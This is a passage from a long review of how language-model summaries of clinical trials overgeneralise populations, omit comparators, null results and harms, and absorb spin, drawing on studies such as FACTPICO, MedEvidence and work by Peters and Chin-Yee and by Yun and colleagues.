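| Placebo | Average blood sugar rose on the placebo and fell on dulaglutide | Dulaglutide beat the usual drugs |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | The result covers any dose |
| 26 weeks | The placebo group switched to dulaglutide after that | The trial showed a benefit lasting years |
| Background treatment | Participants had lifestyle treatment alone or with metformin, and some also took insulin | Dulaglutide can replace metformin |
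| No effect on BMI | BMI changed about as much on the drug as on the placebo | The drug helps young people lose weight |

Leaving out the BMI result is more likely to mislead a patient than leaving out the dose, which a doctor will choose. Dulaglutide is in the same class as semaglutide, which is famous as a weight-loss drug, and everyone in the trial had a BMI above the 85th percentile. A family reading "effective" could easily expect weight loss, the one benefit tested in the trial that didn't appear.

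As with the add-on trials described earlier, leaving out the background treatment could affect a patient's decision. A teenager who dislikes metformin might hope to take dulaglutide instead, but the trial did not test that swap.

The summary also leaves out how the benefit came about. The trial measured glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. It rose by 0.6 percentage points on the placebo and fell by 0.6 or 0.9 on dulaglutide, depending on the dose. The drug's effect was therefore 1.2 to 1.5 points, of which 0.6 came from preventing the rise seen on the placebo.

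The summary adds the word "safe", but the trial's concluding sentence doesn't mention safety. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes* reports that 69% of the placebo group had an adverse event, as did 75% of the lower-dose group and 73% of the higher-dose group. Nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea were more common on the drug, but mostly mild and short-lived.

The FDA has approved dulaglutide for young people aged 10 and over with type 2 diabetes, so LLaMA 3.3's sentence is close to the regulator's view. Peters and Chin-Yee warn that generic statements like this one could lead doctors to use unsafe treatments, but that seems too strong for this drug. The main risk here is false expectations.

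The description of the population had also started to widen before the model summarised the trial. *Pediatric diabetes update* lists the entry criteria, which limited the trial to people aged 10 to 17 with a BMI above the 85th percentile, glycated haemoglobin between 6.5% and 11.0%, and stable doses of any metformin or insulin. The trial's conclusion shortens this to "youths with type 2 diabetes", and the model kept that phrase. "Youths" could include people the trial did not enrol, such as a nine-year-old or a thin teenager with very high blood sugar.

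### How laypeople, scientists and models read generics

If most of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted were switches of tense, it matters whether readers respond to tense. Utrecht University's statement about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective". This example changes the tense and also deletes "in this study".

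To test how people interpret such wording, Peters and colleagues took 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medical papers and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). They showed one version of each conclusion to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from 2025, answered the same questions in 50 runs each.

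With all groups combined, participants rated generics as applying more widely than past-tense versions (by 0.36 points) and hedged versions (by 0.30 points). The groups differed in how they rated the generics.

| Rating of generics, compared with laypeople | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likelihood of using or sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
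| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

A biomedical researcher who writes "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" therefore probably means something narrower than a lay reader will understand. The gap is modest, at about half a point on a five-point scale. The gap between researchers and the general public may be larger, because 179 of the 192 "laypeople" had a bachelor's degree.

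Psychologists and biomedical researchers gave clearly lower ratings to findings stated in the past tense than to generic ones, while laypeople rated them only somewhat lower. Peters and colleagues conclude that advising writers to use the past tense may not reliably stop the public from overgeneralising.

This makes the tense changes in the 4,900 summaries look less harmful for lay readers. If people take "reduced" almost as broadly as "reduces", a model that swaps them doesn't change readers' beliefs much. A summary for the public should name the people in the trial rather than rely on tense. The experiment didn't test whether this works, since it presented conclusions without any description of the study.

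The models' high ratings suggest that chatbots may write generics because they associate this form with strong and widely applicable findings. But rating a sentence is a different task from writing one, and a model can rate generics highly yet rarely choose them. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave generics the highest scores of any group for how widely they apply. When asked how best to report a statistically significant finding from one study, however, it chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" in only 2 of 50 runs.

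ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording in 26 of its 50 runs, and one of those runs produced the argument that hedging "can dilute the message" for people without expertise. Among the humans who picked a wording, 6% chose the generic one and 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". Many of them thought the generic wording sounded overconfident.

### Age groups in summaries of several studies

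A summary that combines many studies has more populations to cover. Aghaebe and colleagues tested whether models preserve information about age, using 44 systematic reviews that covered about 1,200 studies. Each review was about children, adults or older adults. For each one, a model wrote a review abstract from the abstracts of the individual studies. The researchers then checked how many of the age-related terms in the published review's abstract, such as "young adults" or "early childhood", also appeared in the model's version.

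| Population of the review | GPT-4.1 Nano | Qwen2.5-14B | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 84% | 97% | 91% |
| Adults | 81% | 78% | 45% |
| Older adults | 92% | 98% | 95% |

All three models kept the fewest age terms in reviews about adults. This may be because writers treat adults as the default and mention their age less prominently, though Aghaebe and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. An adult reader may lose little, since they would naturally and correctly assume that the studies enrolled adults, but a parent looking for advice about a child could be misled.

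Telling the models which population the studies covered had mixed effects. For adults, it raised Qwen's retention from 78% to 93%, lowered GPT-4.1 Nano's from 81% to 62% and left Longformer's unchanged. The models left out some specific terms that a doctor would want, such as "residents in aged care settings".

These figures have several limitations. Each age group had only 14 or 15 reviews, and the researchers tested for differences between models rather than between age groups. Longformer dates from 2020, and the other two models were small even by 2025 standards.

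The scoring also compared each summary with the published review's abstract instead of the abstracts the model had read. A model could therefore lose points for omitting an age range that wasn't in its input, or for including a detail that came from one of those abstracts. For example, in a review about helping young adults stop smoking, the researchers counted "prisoners" as a hallucination, but one of the underlying studies might well have taken place in a prison.

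### Newer systems

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's study in full on the models of late 2026. Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, and found that the same generalisations "did not reliably appear". Grawitch presents this as no more than an anecdote, and the test used only one article, which didn't report a clinical trial.

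In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, on four sets of research questions. They used a language model to identify each report's main conclusions, gather evidence for and against them from the cited documents, and score how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence.

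For every system and every set of questions, at least 22% of conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed. On the largest set, the share was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, just over half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One recurring pattern, which Singha Roy and colleagues call scope expansion, was stating a result from a particular experimental condition as a general truth. For instance, one report claimed that a whole family of AI models needs far fewer parameters and is less prone to overfitting, when the sources supported these advantages only in certain comparisons.

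A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the model's judgements that a conclusion was materially too strong, so the true percentages could be much lower. The percentages also include faults other than widening, such as combining separate findings into an unsupported claim, and the questions were not about clinical trials.

Unlike a model summarising an abstract, the agents may never have seen the limits on a finding. On the largest set of questions, GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied mainly on search results.

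The systems ranked differently in the two sets of tests, which is another reason to be cautious about recommending a particular company's models. Claude did best in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, but in these newer ones Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 overstated conclusions roughly twice as often as the two GPT 5.6 systems.

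## Losing the evidence of effect

A summary can describe the patients correctly, name both treatments and still misreport how the two groups compared. It may leave out the direction, size or uncertainty of the difference, a null result (no significant difference), or a harm.

A reader told only that a drug "works" learns the direction of its effect, but not the size or the uncertainty. If a summary leaves out null results or harms, the reader may mistake the treatment's successes for the full list of results.

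### The evidence inference task

A reviewer has to identify a trial's finding before checking whether a summary kept it. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues, 2019) defines this first step as a task called evidence inference. A model receives the full report of a trial and a prompt that names an intervention, a comparator and an outcome. It has to decide whether the intervention significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference, relative to the comparator.

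Doctors wrote 10,137 of these prompts about 2,419 trial reports and marked the passage that supported each answer. One prompt compares the effects of two drugs for type 2 diabetes, liraglutide and rosiglitazone, each taken with a third drug, glimepiride, on the ratio of proinsulin to insulin. The answer is that liraglutide significantly decreased the ratio. This gives only the direction of the change, so a reader still has to know whether a lower ratio is good.

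The prompt has to name all three elements because one trial can support several answers. In 67% of the reports, at least two prompts had different answers. In one trial, infliximab made no significant difference to period pain compared with a placebo, but it significantly increased the use of painkillers. A summary that mentioned only the pain result would be accurate but leave out the more worrying finding.

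The most common answer was "no significant difference", at 44%, so a summary that reports only what changed will omit a large share of what trials find. Abstracts may also omit a lot, since the doctors marked the supporting passage in the abstract only 40.5% of the time.

*Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) enlarged the dataset by 25%, and Joseph and colleagues took FACTPICO's abstracts and findings from this version. FACTPICO's raters looked for each marked finding in the summary, and the summaries reported findings less accurately than the intervention or the outcome. The raters' instructions don't specify whether an accurate summary must give the size of a difference or its uncertainty, and the three answers in the evidence inference task cover neither, so "the drug reduced flares" could pass both tests.

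### Direction, size and uncertainty

One FACTPICO abstract compares keyhole surgery with open surgery for a blockage where urine drains from the kidney. Patients needed an average of 107 mg of the painkiller diclofenac after keyhole surgery and 682 mg after open surgery. In Llama-2's summary, keyhole surgery "needs more medicine to help with pain after the surgery". The same sentence lists a longer operation as another drawback, and fewer problems and a shorter hospital stay as advantages, so a patient would have no reason to suspect that the claim about pain was backwards.

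Joseph and colleagues report that 25% of Llama-2's summaries contradicted the source at least once, as did 10% of GPT-4's and 9% of Alpaca's. These figures don't measure how often a model reversed a result, because they include contradictions of every kind and the two raters often disagreed about what counted as one.

Models can also report the direction of an effect correctly and leave out everything else about it. Llama-2's summary of the Afghan malaria trial described the new combination as "better than chloroquine" at preventing malaria from coming back. In the planned analysis, malaria came back in 2.8% of patients on the combination and 8.9% of those on chloroquine. Doctors would have to give about 16 patients the combination instead of chloroquine to prevent one recurrence (90% confidence interval about 10 to 38). "Better" would also be true if that number were 1,000, so without a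 figure the word is of little use to a health service deciding whether to pay for a newer drug.

The student who rated that summary complained instead that it mentioned only recurrence and left out side effects and the time to recovery. A patient might well accept a slightly higher chance of recurrence to avoid an unpleasant drug, but can't make that choice from a summary that reports only one outcome.

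### An aim restated as a finding

Llama-2 generated the claim that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones" from a sentence stating the researchers' aim, which was to determine "if raloxifene prevents the negative effects of diabetes" on the bones of diabetes-prone rats.

An aim of this kind contains the result the researchers hope for. Removing "aimed to determine if" turns it into a confident claim that raloxifene prevents these effects, with almost every word taken from the source.

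Joseph and colleagues print the study's aim but not its result, and Llama-2's claim may happen to match what the researchers found in rats. But Llama-2 could have written the same sentence whatever the study found, so the sentence gives the reader no evidence about the drug.

A summary that stopped at the aim would be safer. "Researchers tested whether raloxifene protects the bones of rats with diabetes" also leaves out the finding, but the reader can tell it is missing and look for it.

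### Absence of evidence and evidence of no effect

A trial can fail to find a significant difference because the treatments do about equally well, or because it was too small to show whether they do. To distinguish these cases, a reader needs the confidence interval and some idea of how large a difference would matter.

Suppose patients with joint disease would consider a drug worthwhile if it gave pain relief to five more people in a hundred. The invented trial described earlier found three more in a hundred, with an interval from −3.9 to 9.9. That interval includes a worthwhile benefit, so the trial is a case of absence of evidence. Now suppose a much larger trial, with 20,000 people in each group, found relief in 49.5% on the drug and 49% on the placebo. The interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.5, which is evidence that any benefit is too small to matter. In the evidence inference task,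 both trials would get the answer "no significant difference".

Researchers themselves often blur the two. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how spin affects language models, reprints the abstract of a trial in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The trial compared two drugs, labelled treatment A and comparator B in the reprint, by how long patients went before their cancer progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The rate on treatment A could therefore have been anything from 26% lower to 14% higher.

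| Description of the result | Where it comes from | Does the interval support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A was "as effective as" B | The published abstract | No, since A could be somewhat worse |
| A was "not more effective than" B | A version that researchers rewrote to remove spin | Not quite, since A could be considerably better |
| The trial did not show that A was more effective than B | Suggested here | Yes |

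Even the version written as an example of neutral reporting presents a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence that there is no effect. The medical abstracts used to train a summary-writing model will contain many similar sentences.

Claiming that two treatments are equivalent because they did not differ significantly is a recognised kind of spin. It appears in the classification that *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* applies to acupuncture trials. Such a claim counts as spin even in non-inferiority trials. *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* includes cases where authors failed to establish non-inferiority but still claimed equivalence.

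This mistake can lead patients to switch to a worse drug after reading that it is "as effective as" their current one, or to turn down a drug that helps after reading that it "makes no difference".

### A good secondary result in place of the main one

Researchers choose a primary outcome in advance because a trial that measures many outcomes will probably show an effect on at least one of them by chance. If a treatment does nothing and a trial tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. A significant secondary outcome after a null primary one is therefore weak evidence, and a reader who sees only the secondary outcome can't know that.

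Yun and colleagues also reprint an abstract from a trial of colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. The trial tested whether adding another method, "intervention A", would detect more precancerous changes. Across all the women, the detection rate was 21.8% with the addition and 19.9% without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.143).

The reprinted passages of the published abstract don't give the trial's overall result. They report a benefit among women with mildly abnormal test results, where detection was 14.4% against 11.4%, and conclude that the addition brings "a clinically meaningful increase". The p-value for this subgroup was 0.035, but it came from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is not significant. A model could summarise this abstract accurately and the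 reader would still not learn that the trial's overall result was null.

Spin is common when a trial's main result is disappointing. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 reports of cardiovascular trials whose primary outcomes were not significant and found spin in 57% of the abstracts. In their results sections, 13 abstracts focused on significant secondary outcomes and 10 on significant subgroups.

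Spun abstracts can also leave out unfavourable figures. The original breast cancer abstract omits the percentage of patients who died in each group, which the neutral version gives as 35.4% on treatment A and 33.5% on comparator B. The difference is small and could easily be due to chance, but a patient would want to know that there was no sign of longer survival on treatment A.

When a spun abstract includes the null result, models seem to keep it but give it less emphasis. Yun and colleagues include three plain language summaries of spun abstracts, and all three mention that the treatment failed on an important outcome. In one, about a leukaemia trial in children, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B wrote that the medicine "didn't really change how long the kids lived", but also that it improved their blood counts, that girls did better on it than boys, and that using it "was a good thing for survival".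 A parent could conclude from this summary either that the medicine helped children survive or that it didn't. When given the neutral abstract of the same trial, the same model wrote that the treatment "wasn't better than the regular medicine".

### How much spin sways models

The 30 spun abstracts that Yun and colleagues used come from *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), an experiment on clinicians led by Isabelle Boutron. All 30 report cancer trials that found no significant difference on any primary outcome. Boutron's team rewrote each abstract without the spin, kept it within 25 words of its original length and hid the names of the treatments. They randomly assigned each of 300 clinicians one abstract, with or without spin, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the average rating by 0.71 points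 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

Yun and colleagues asked 22 models the same question about each of the 60 abstracts. These included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several smaller models trained on medical text, all from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also tried three ways of reducing the effect.

| Who rated the treatment | Average rise in the rating due to spin |
|---|---|
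| Clinicians | 0.71 |
| Models, with the plain question | 3.38 |
| Models that were told whether they had earlier judged the abstract to contain spin | 2.59 |
| Models that were told correctly whether the abstract contained spin | 1.94 |
| Models that had to check for spin and then rate, in one prompt | 1.14 |

With the plain question, spin swayed every model more than it swayed the average clinician. Spin also led clinicians to rate the trials as 0.59 points less rigorous, while the models rated them as slightly more rigorous.

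The models' failure to recognise spin explains only part of this. When prompted to say whether an abstract contained spin, they were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, yet spin still raised its ratings by more than it raised the clinicians'. Apparently a model that can identify spin may not allow for it unless prompted to.

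Some of the models' shift was reasonable, because the paired abstracts don't always contain the same results. GPT-4o Mini gave intervention A a 7 for the spun colposcopy abstract and a 3 for the neutral one, but only the neutral one reported the null result for all the women. This can't explain the gap between models and clinicians, who read the same pairs. Models may also use the extremes of a 0-to-10 scale more freely than clinicians do, which would exaggerate the gap.

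Asking a model to check for spin first brought the average shift in its ratings within the range of uncertainty around the clinicians' figure. But the prompt also told the model to be more sceptical of any spun abstract, so it may have rated treatments lower because it was told to, without weighing the numbers any better. GPT-4o Mini's rating for the spun colposcopy abstract fell from 7 to 4, still higher than the 2 it gave the neutral version under the same prompt.

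To find out whether spin reaches summaries for patients, Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts for a fifth grader. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated the treatments from the rewritten versions alone. Spin in the original abstracts raised GPT-4o Mini's ratings by 3.59 points and Claude's by 2.47, about as much as when the two models rated the treatments from the abstracts. So the summaries carried the spin over, though Yun and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rewriting had added to it.

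The size of this effect on patients is less clear. The ratings depended more on which model judged the summary than on which model wrote it, and no human readers took part. Yun and colleagues also tested their improved prompts only on ratings, so their experiment doesn't show whether "check for spin first" produces a better summary.

### How much spin sways patients

Few researchers have measured how spin affects readers. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review from 2017, found only two such studies among 35 reports on spin. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, later tested spin's effect on patients and caregivers.

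The researchers chose 30 real news stories about drug studies and rewrote each one without spin. In each of their three trials, 300 members of a large online patient community read one story and rated the treatment's likely benefit from 0 to 10.

| What the news story was about | Rating with spin | Rating without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal research | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
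| An early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| A later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

When a story had spin, patients gave laboratory and animal research about as much credit as a randomised trial. Sentences like Llama-2's about raloxifene are therefore more worrying, because readers may expect a finding to help patients even when they know it comes from animals.

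Boutron and colleagues also added cautions to the stories when they removed the spin. For studies without a control group, for example, they explained that without untreated patients for comparison, nobody could know whether the treatment had caused the improvement. The difference between the versions therefore combines the effects of removing spin and supplying missing context. This combination is useful for judging summaries, because a good summary should do both.

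The participants were also unusual. The researchers emailed 80,763 members and got 900 completed responses, mostly from women over 50. More than half said they relied on health news when making decisions about their health, so they are at least the sort of readers who might ask a chatbot about a trial.

Spin affected these patients more than it did the clinicians in the 2014 experiment. Boutron and colleagues suggest that clinicians have more practice at interpreting research, and that abstracts give readers figures to weigh against the authors' enthusiasm. A plain language summary usually removes those figures. If it keeps the enthusiasm, it may influence a patient more than the original abstract influenced a doctor. None of these studies tested that directly by giving patients a model's summary of a spun abstract.

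### When several trials disagree

The uncertainty is harder to preserve when several trials address the same question, because they may conflict or all be weak. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* with MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, a model receives the studies behind the review's conclusion and has to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another.

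The five permitted answers in MedEvidence are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the evidence and could not draw a firm conclusion from it. "Insufficient data" means no study had measured the outcome adequately. MedEvidence therefore separates some cases that the three answers in the evidence inference task combine.

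The best of the 25 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The best clinician, working under a time limit, scored higher than any model but below 75%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They were also less accurate when the reviewers had little confidence in the evidence. According to the appendices to *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper with 24 models, every model did poorly on "uncertain effect". The better models rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference".

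Models did well when asked about a specific harm on which the trials agreed. Two trials in people with cancer of the oesophagus found that adding surgery to chemotherapy and radiotherapy led to more deaths from treatment (9.3% against 0.8% in one, 12.8% against 3.5% in the other). When asked about these deaths, 21 of the 24 models gave the right answer. This doesn't show that models would mention the deaths if asked only to summarise the trials.

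The two versions of the paper also print some of the models' wrong answers. The resuscitation example doesn't name the model, and the others came from DeepSeek V3.

| Question | Review's answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do more people survive if untrained bystanders give chest compressions without stopping for rescue breaths? | Higher | No difference |
| Does methylphenidate reduce fatigue, compared with a placebo? | No difference | Lower |
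| Do coronavirus infections change if pupils and staff take daily tests instead of isolating after contact with a case? | Uncertain effect | No difference |
| Does closing a small hole in the heart prevent more strokes than medication does? | No difference | Uncertain effect |

Three trials addressed the resuscitation question, and none found a significant difference. When the reviewers pooled them, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The model described survival rates as similar in all three trials and concluded that there was no difference. Each trial was too small to detect the benefit alone, but the model treated the three non-significant results as agreement that there was no benefit.

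The source for the methylphenidate question was a trial in people with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in the drug group and by a smaller, non-significant amount in the placebo group. The reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 treated the separate results for each group as proof that the drug worked, but one of two nearly equal changes can be significant while the other is not. All 24 models got this question wrong.

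The models all got the school question wrong too. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because the confidence interval was wide and many of the staff's test results were missing. DeepSeek V3's answer included neither problem. It also used the figures for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections. In a summary with the same mistakes, a head teacher would read that daily testing is as safe as isolation, although the reviewers thought the evidence too weak to support a conclusion.

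The heart question shows that models don't always err towards confidence. None of the three trials found a significant benefit in its main analysis, but one did when it counted only patients who had followed the protocol. DeepSeek V3 gave weight to that result and answered "uncertain effect", which is at least defensible. Sixteen of the 24 models agreed with the review. The benchmark uses "no difference" both when reviewers wrote "no difference" and when they wrote "no significant difference", so the label mixes evidence of no effect with absence of evidence. This may explain some of the models' confusion between "no difference" and "uncertain effect".

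Disagreement between studies seemed to affect accuracy a great deal. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source study supported the review's conclusion, and 41% of the time when none did. However, Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to judge what each study supported, so a study it misread would count as disagreeing with the review, which probably makes the gap look wider than it is. Disagreement also can't explain all the errors, because in the 2025 version no model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single source.

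The models were less accurate on weak evidence than on strong evidence even when Polzak and colleagues prompted them to describe every study's design and population and to grade the strength of its evidence before answering. The prompt helped the five models that had done worst, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%.

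## What makes models drop elements, and what keeps them in

The mixed results in MedEvidence suggest that longer instructions don't reliably help a model interpret evidence. But they do seem to reduce omissions, provided they name the elements the summary has to include.

Researchers have also blamed simplification, incomplete sources, random choices of wording and the way developers train models. Few of these causes have been tested directly more than once on trial summaries, so none of the evidence should be graded above moderate.

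### Prompts that name the elements

The Trial Files team compared the bare instruction "Summarize this abstract" with a longer prompt that fixed the summary's structure, listed the trial elements to report and told the model to leave out any that the abstract didn't report. Zorcic and colleagues revised the longer prompt repeatedly and, once it was final, measured how often each element was present and correct.

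| Characteristic | Bare prompt | Prompt naming the elements | Share of losses and errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% | 75% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% | 53% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% | 78% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% | 81% |
| Study phase | 54.5% | 97.1% | 94% |
| Sample size | 44.8% | 85.4% | 74% |

About one summary in four omitted or garbled the comparison groups with the bare prompt, compared with about one in 19 with the longer prompt. Evidently, the model could find these groups in most abstracts but left them out because the bare prompt didn't require them.

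Four of the 96 summaries (4.2%) contained information that wasn't in the abstract. A prompt that lists elements might lead a model to invent the ones it can't find, but the paper doesn't give the rate for the bare prompt, so we can't tell whether the list made such additions more common.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The paper doesn't mention blinding its one reviewer to which prompt had produced each summary. The team also used the bare prompt before the longer one, and the newsletter changed models during that period. Newer models may therefore account for part of the improvement, but probably not for gains as large as 19 points for comparison groups and 41 for sample size. This evidence is moderate, but it is the best available for any of the proposed causes.

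Tailored instructions had a smaller effect on other kinds of document. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models on five sets of texts. The human summaries won 75% of comparisons on informativeness and 74% on faithfulness to the source when the models' prompt was a single sentence, and 71% and 68% when the prompt included guidance about the subject.

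Patients are unlikely to write a good prompt themselves, because they would have to know what a comparator is to ask for one. *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* randomly assigned 300 people to one of three models, with or without simple help in writing prompts. The help improved the models' answers about medical screening, but they still fell short of the standards for evidence-based health information. The study didn't involve trial summaries, but it suggests that developers of summarising tools should build in the list of elements so that users don't have to supply it.

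### Prompts that ask for accuracy

Someone who doesn't know which elements to list might ask the model to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee tested a plain request for a summary, a prompt that told models not to "introduce any inaccuracies", and a prompt that included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion; 20 of the abstracts themselves contained one.

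| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Overall, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). If half of the summaries were generalised after a plain request, about 66% would be after a request for accuracy. Among the models that got worse, the increase ranged from 4 summaries for LLaMA 3.3 70B to 41 for DeepSeek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total fell from 31 to 24, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

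Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one, though they note that this is untested. The word "inaccuracies" also doesn't specify which details to keep. "The drug prevents flares in joint disease" contains no obvious mistake, so a ban on mistakes does little to make a model add "severe". That could explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it made most models worse.

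Zorcic and colleagues checked whether elements were present and correct, while Peters and Chin-Yee looked at the form of the conclusion, mainly its tense. A summary could name the placebo and still state its conclusion in the present tense. Because the two studies measured different things, comparing them doesn't establish that naming elements works and asking for accuracy backfires. There is moderate evidence that asking for accuracy doesn't prevent broad wording, but neither study shows whether it changes how often summaries omit the comparator.

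Forbidding outside information doesn't seem to be enough either. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 records from ClinicalTrials.gov for clinicians, patients and insurers. The prompts told the models to use only the record and to acknowledge missing data instead of filling it in. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, averaging 1.55, while numerical accuracy averaged 2.29.

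The input may have contributed to the problem. Williams wanted the summaries for clinicians to cover side effects and which patients the trial had selected, but the seven fields given to each model included neither adverse events nor entry criteria. If the record doesn't show who the treatment is for, a model can only state that the information is missing or make something up. These models date from 2024 to 2026, so the problem isn't confined to the oldest systems.

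### Simplification

A model keeps the comparator when it copies "compared with placebo" from an abstract, but may drop it when it has to reword the phrase for a fifth grader. Joseph and colleagues found a pattern in FACTPICO that fits this explanation.

| | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert score (1 to 4) | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Overlap with the abstract's wording (ROUGE-L) | 0.479 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
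| Reading level, compared with the abstract | 0.6 grades harder | 2.9 grades easier | 2.9 grades easier |
| Average length in tokens | 171 | 163 | 116 |

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and an exact copy scores 1. The reading level is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Alpaca copied the most and had the highest ROUGE-L score, but its summaries were slightly harder to read than the abstracts. GPT-4 and Llama-2 rephrased nearly everything, so their summaries had lower ROUGE-L scores but were easier to read.

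Joseph and colleagues' experiment is too weak to establish the clear trade-off they describe between simplicity and factuality, because the models differed in their settings as well as their prompts. Alpaca always chose the most likely next word, while GPT-4 and Llama-2 chose partly at random. GPT-4 and Llama-2 also simplified almost equally, yet the gap between their scores (0.33) was larger than the gap between Alpaca and GPT-4 (0.20). The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as simplification did.

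Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *InfoLossQA*, looked more closely at what simplification removes. They had GPT-4 simplify 104 trial abstracts, and two annotators trained in linguistics independently compared each result with its source. The annotators imagined a patient who might benefit from understanding the trial. Whenever something important to this patient had been lost, they wrote a question about it and a plain-language answer. They produced 1,000 question-answer pairs, nearly ten per abstract.

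Of these losses, 26% were deletions and 74% were oversimplifications, in which information stayed in the text but became vague or changed meaning. In one trial, people exercised by turning a crank with their arms, with or without electrical stimulation of their legs. The stimulation improved the function of the main artery in the upper arm. GPT-4 wrote that it could "improve arm function". That sentence still includes the intervention and the comparator, but the outcome has changed from artery function to arm function, so a patient could reasonably expect stronger arms.

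About 42% of the losses came from the methods sections of the abstracts and only 3.5% from the conclusions. Abstracts usually describe the population and the comparator in the methods, so summaries are at particular risk of omitting them. The annotators asked, for example, which mental illnesses a trial had studied and how insulin before meals had compared with a placebo.

Questions about results or consequences were less common, at about 6% of the total. Based on the published percentages, roughly 60% of them concerned deletions, compared with 26% of all losses. So when GPT-4 lost a finding, it more often deleted it than made it vague. These figures are approximate because GPT-4 sorted the questions into types.

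### Recovering losses with questions and answers

The question-and-answer pairs that Trienes and colleagues collected could also supply details that a summary left out. A reader who saw "improve arm function" could open a question about how the researchers measured the benefit and learn that they measured how far the artery widened. The summary would stay simple for readers who didn't want that detail.

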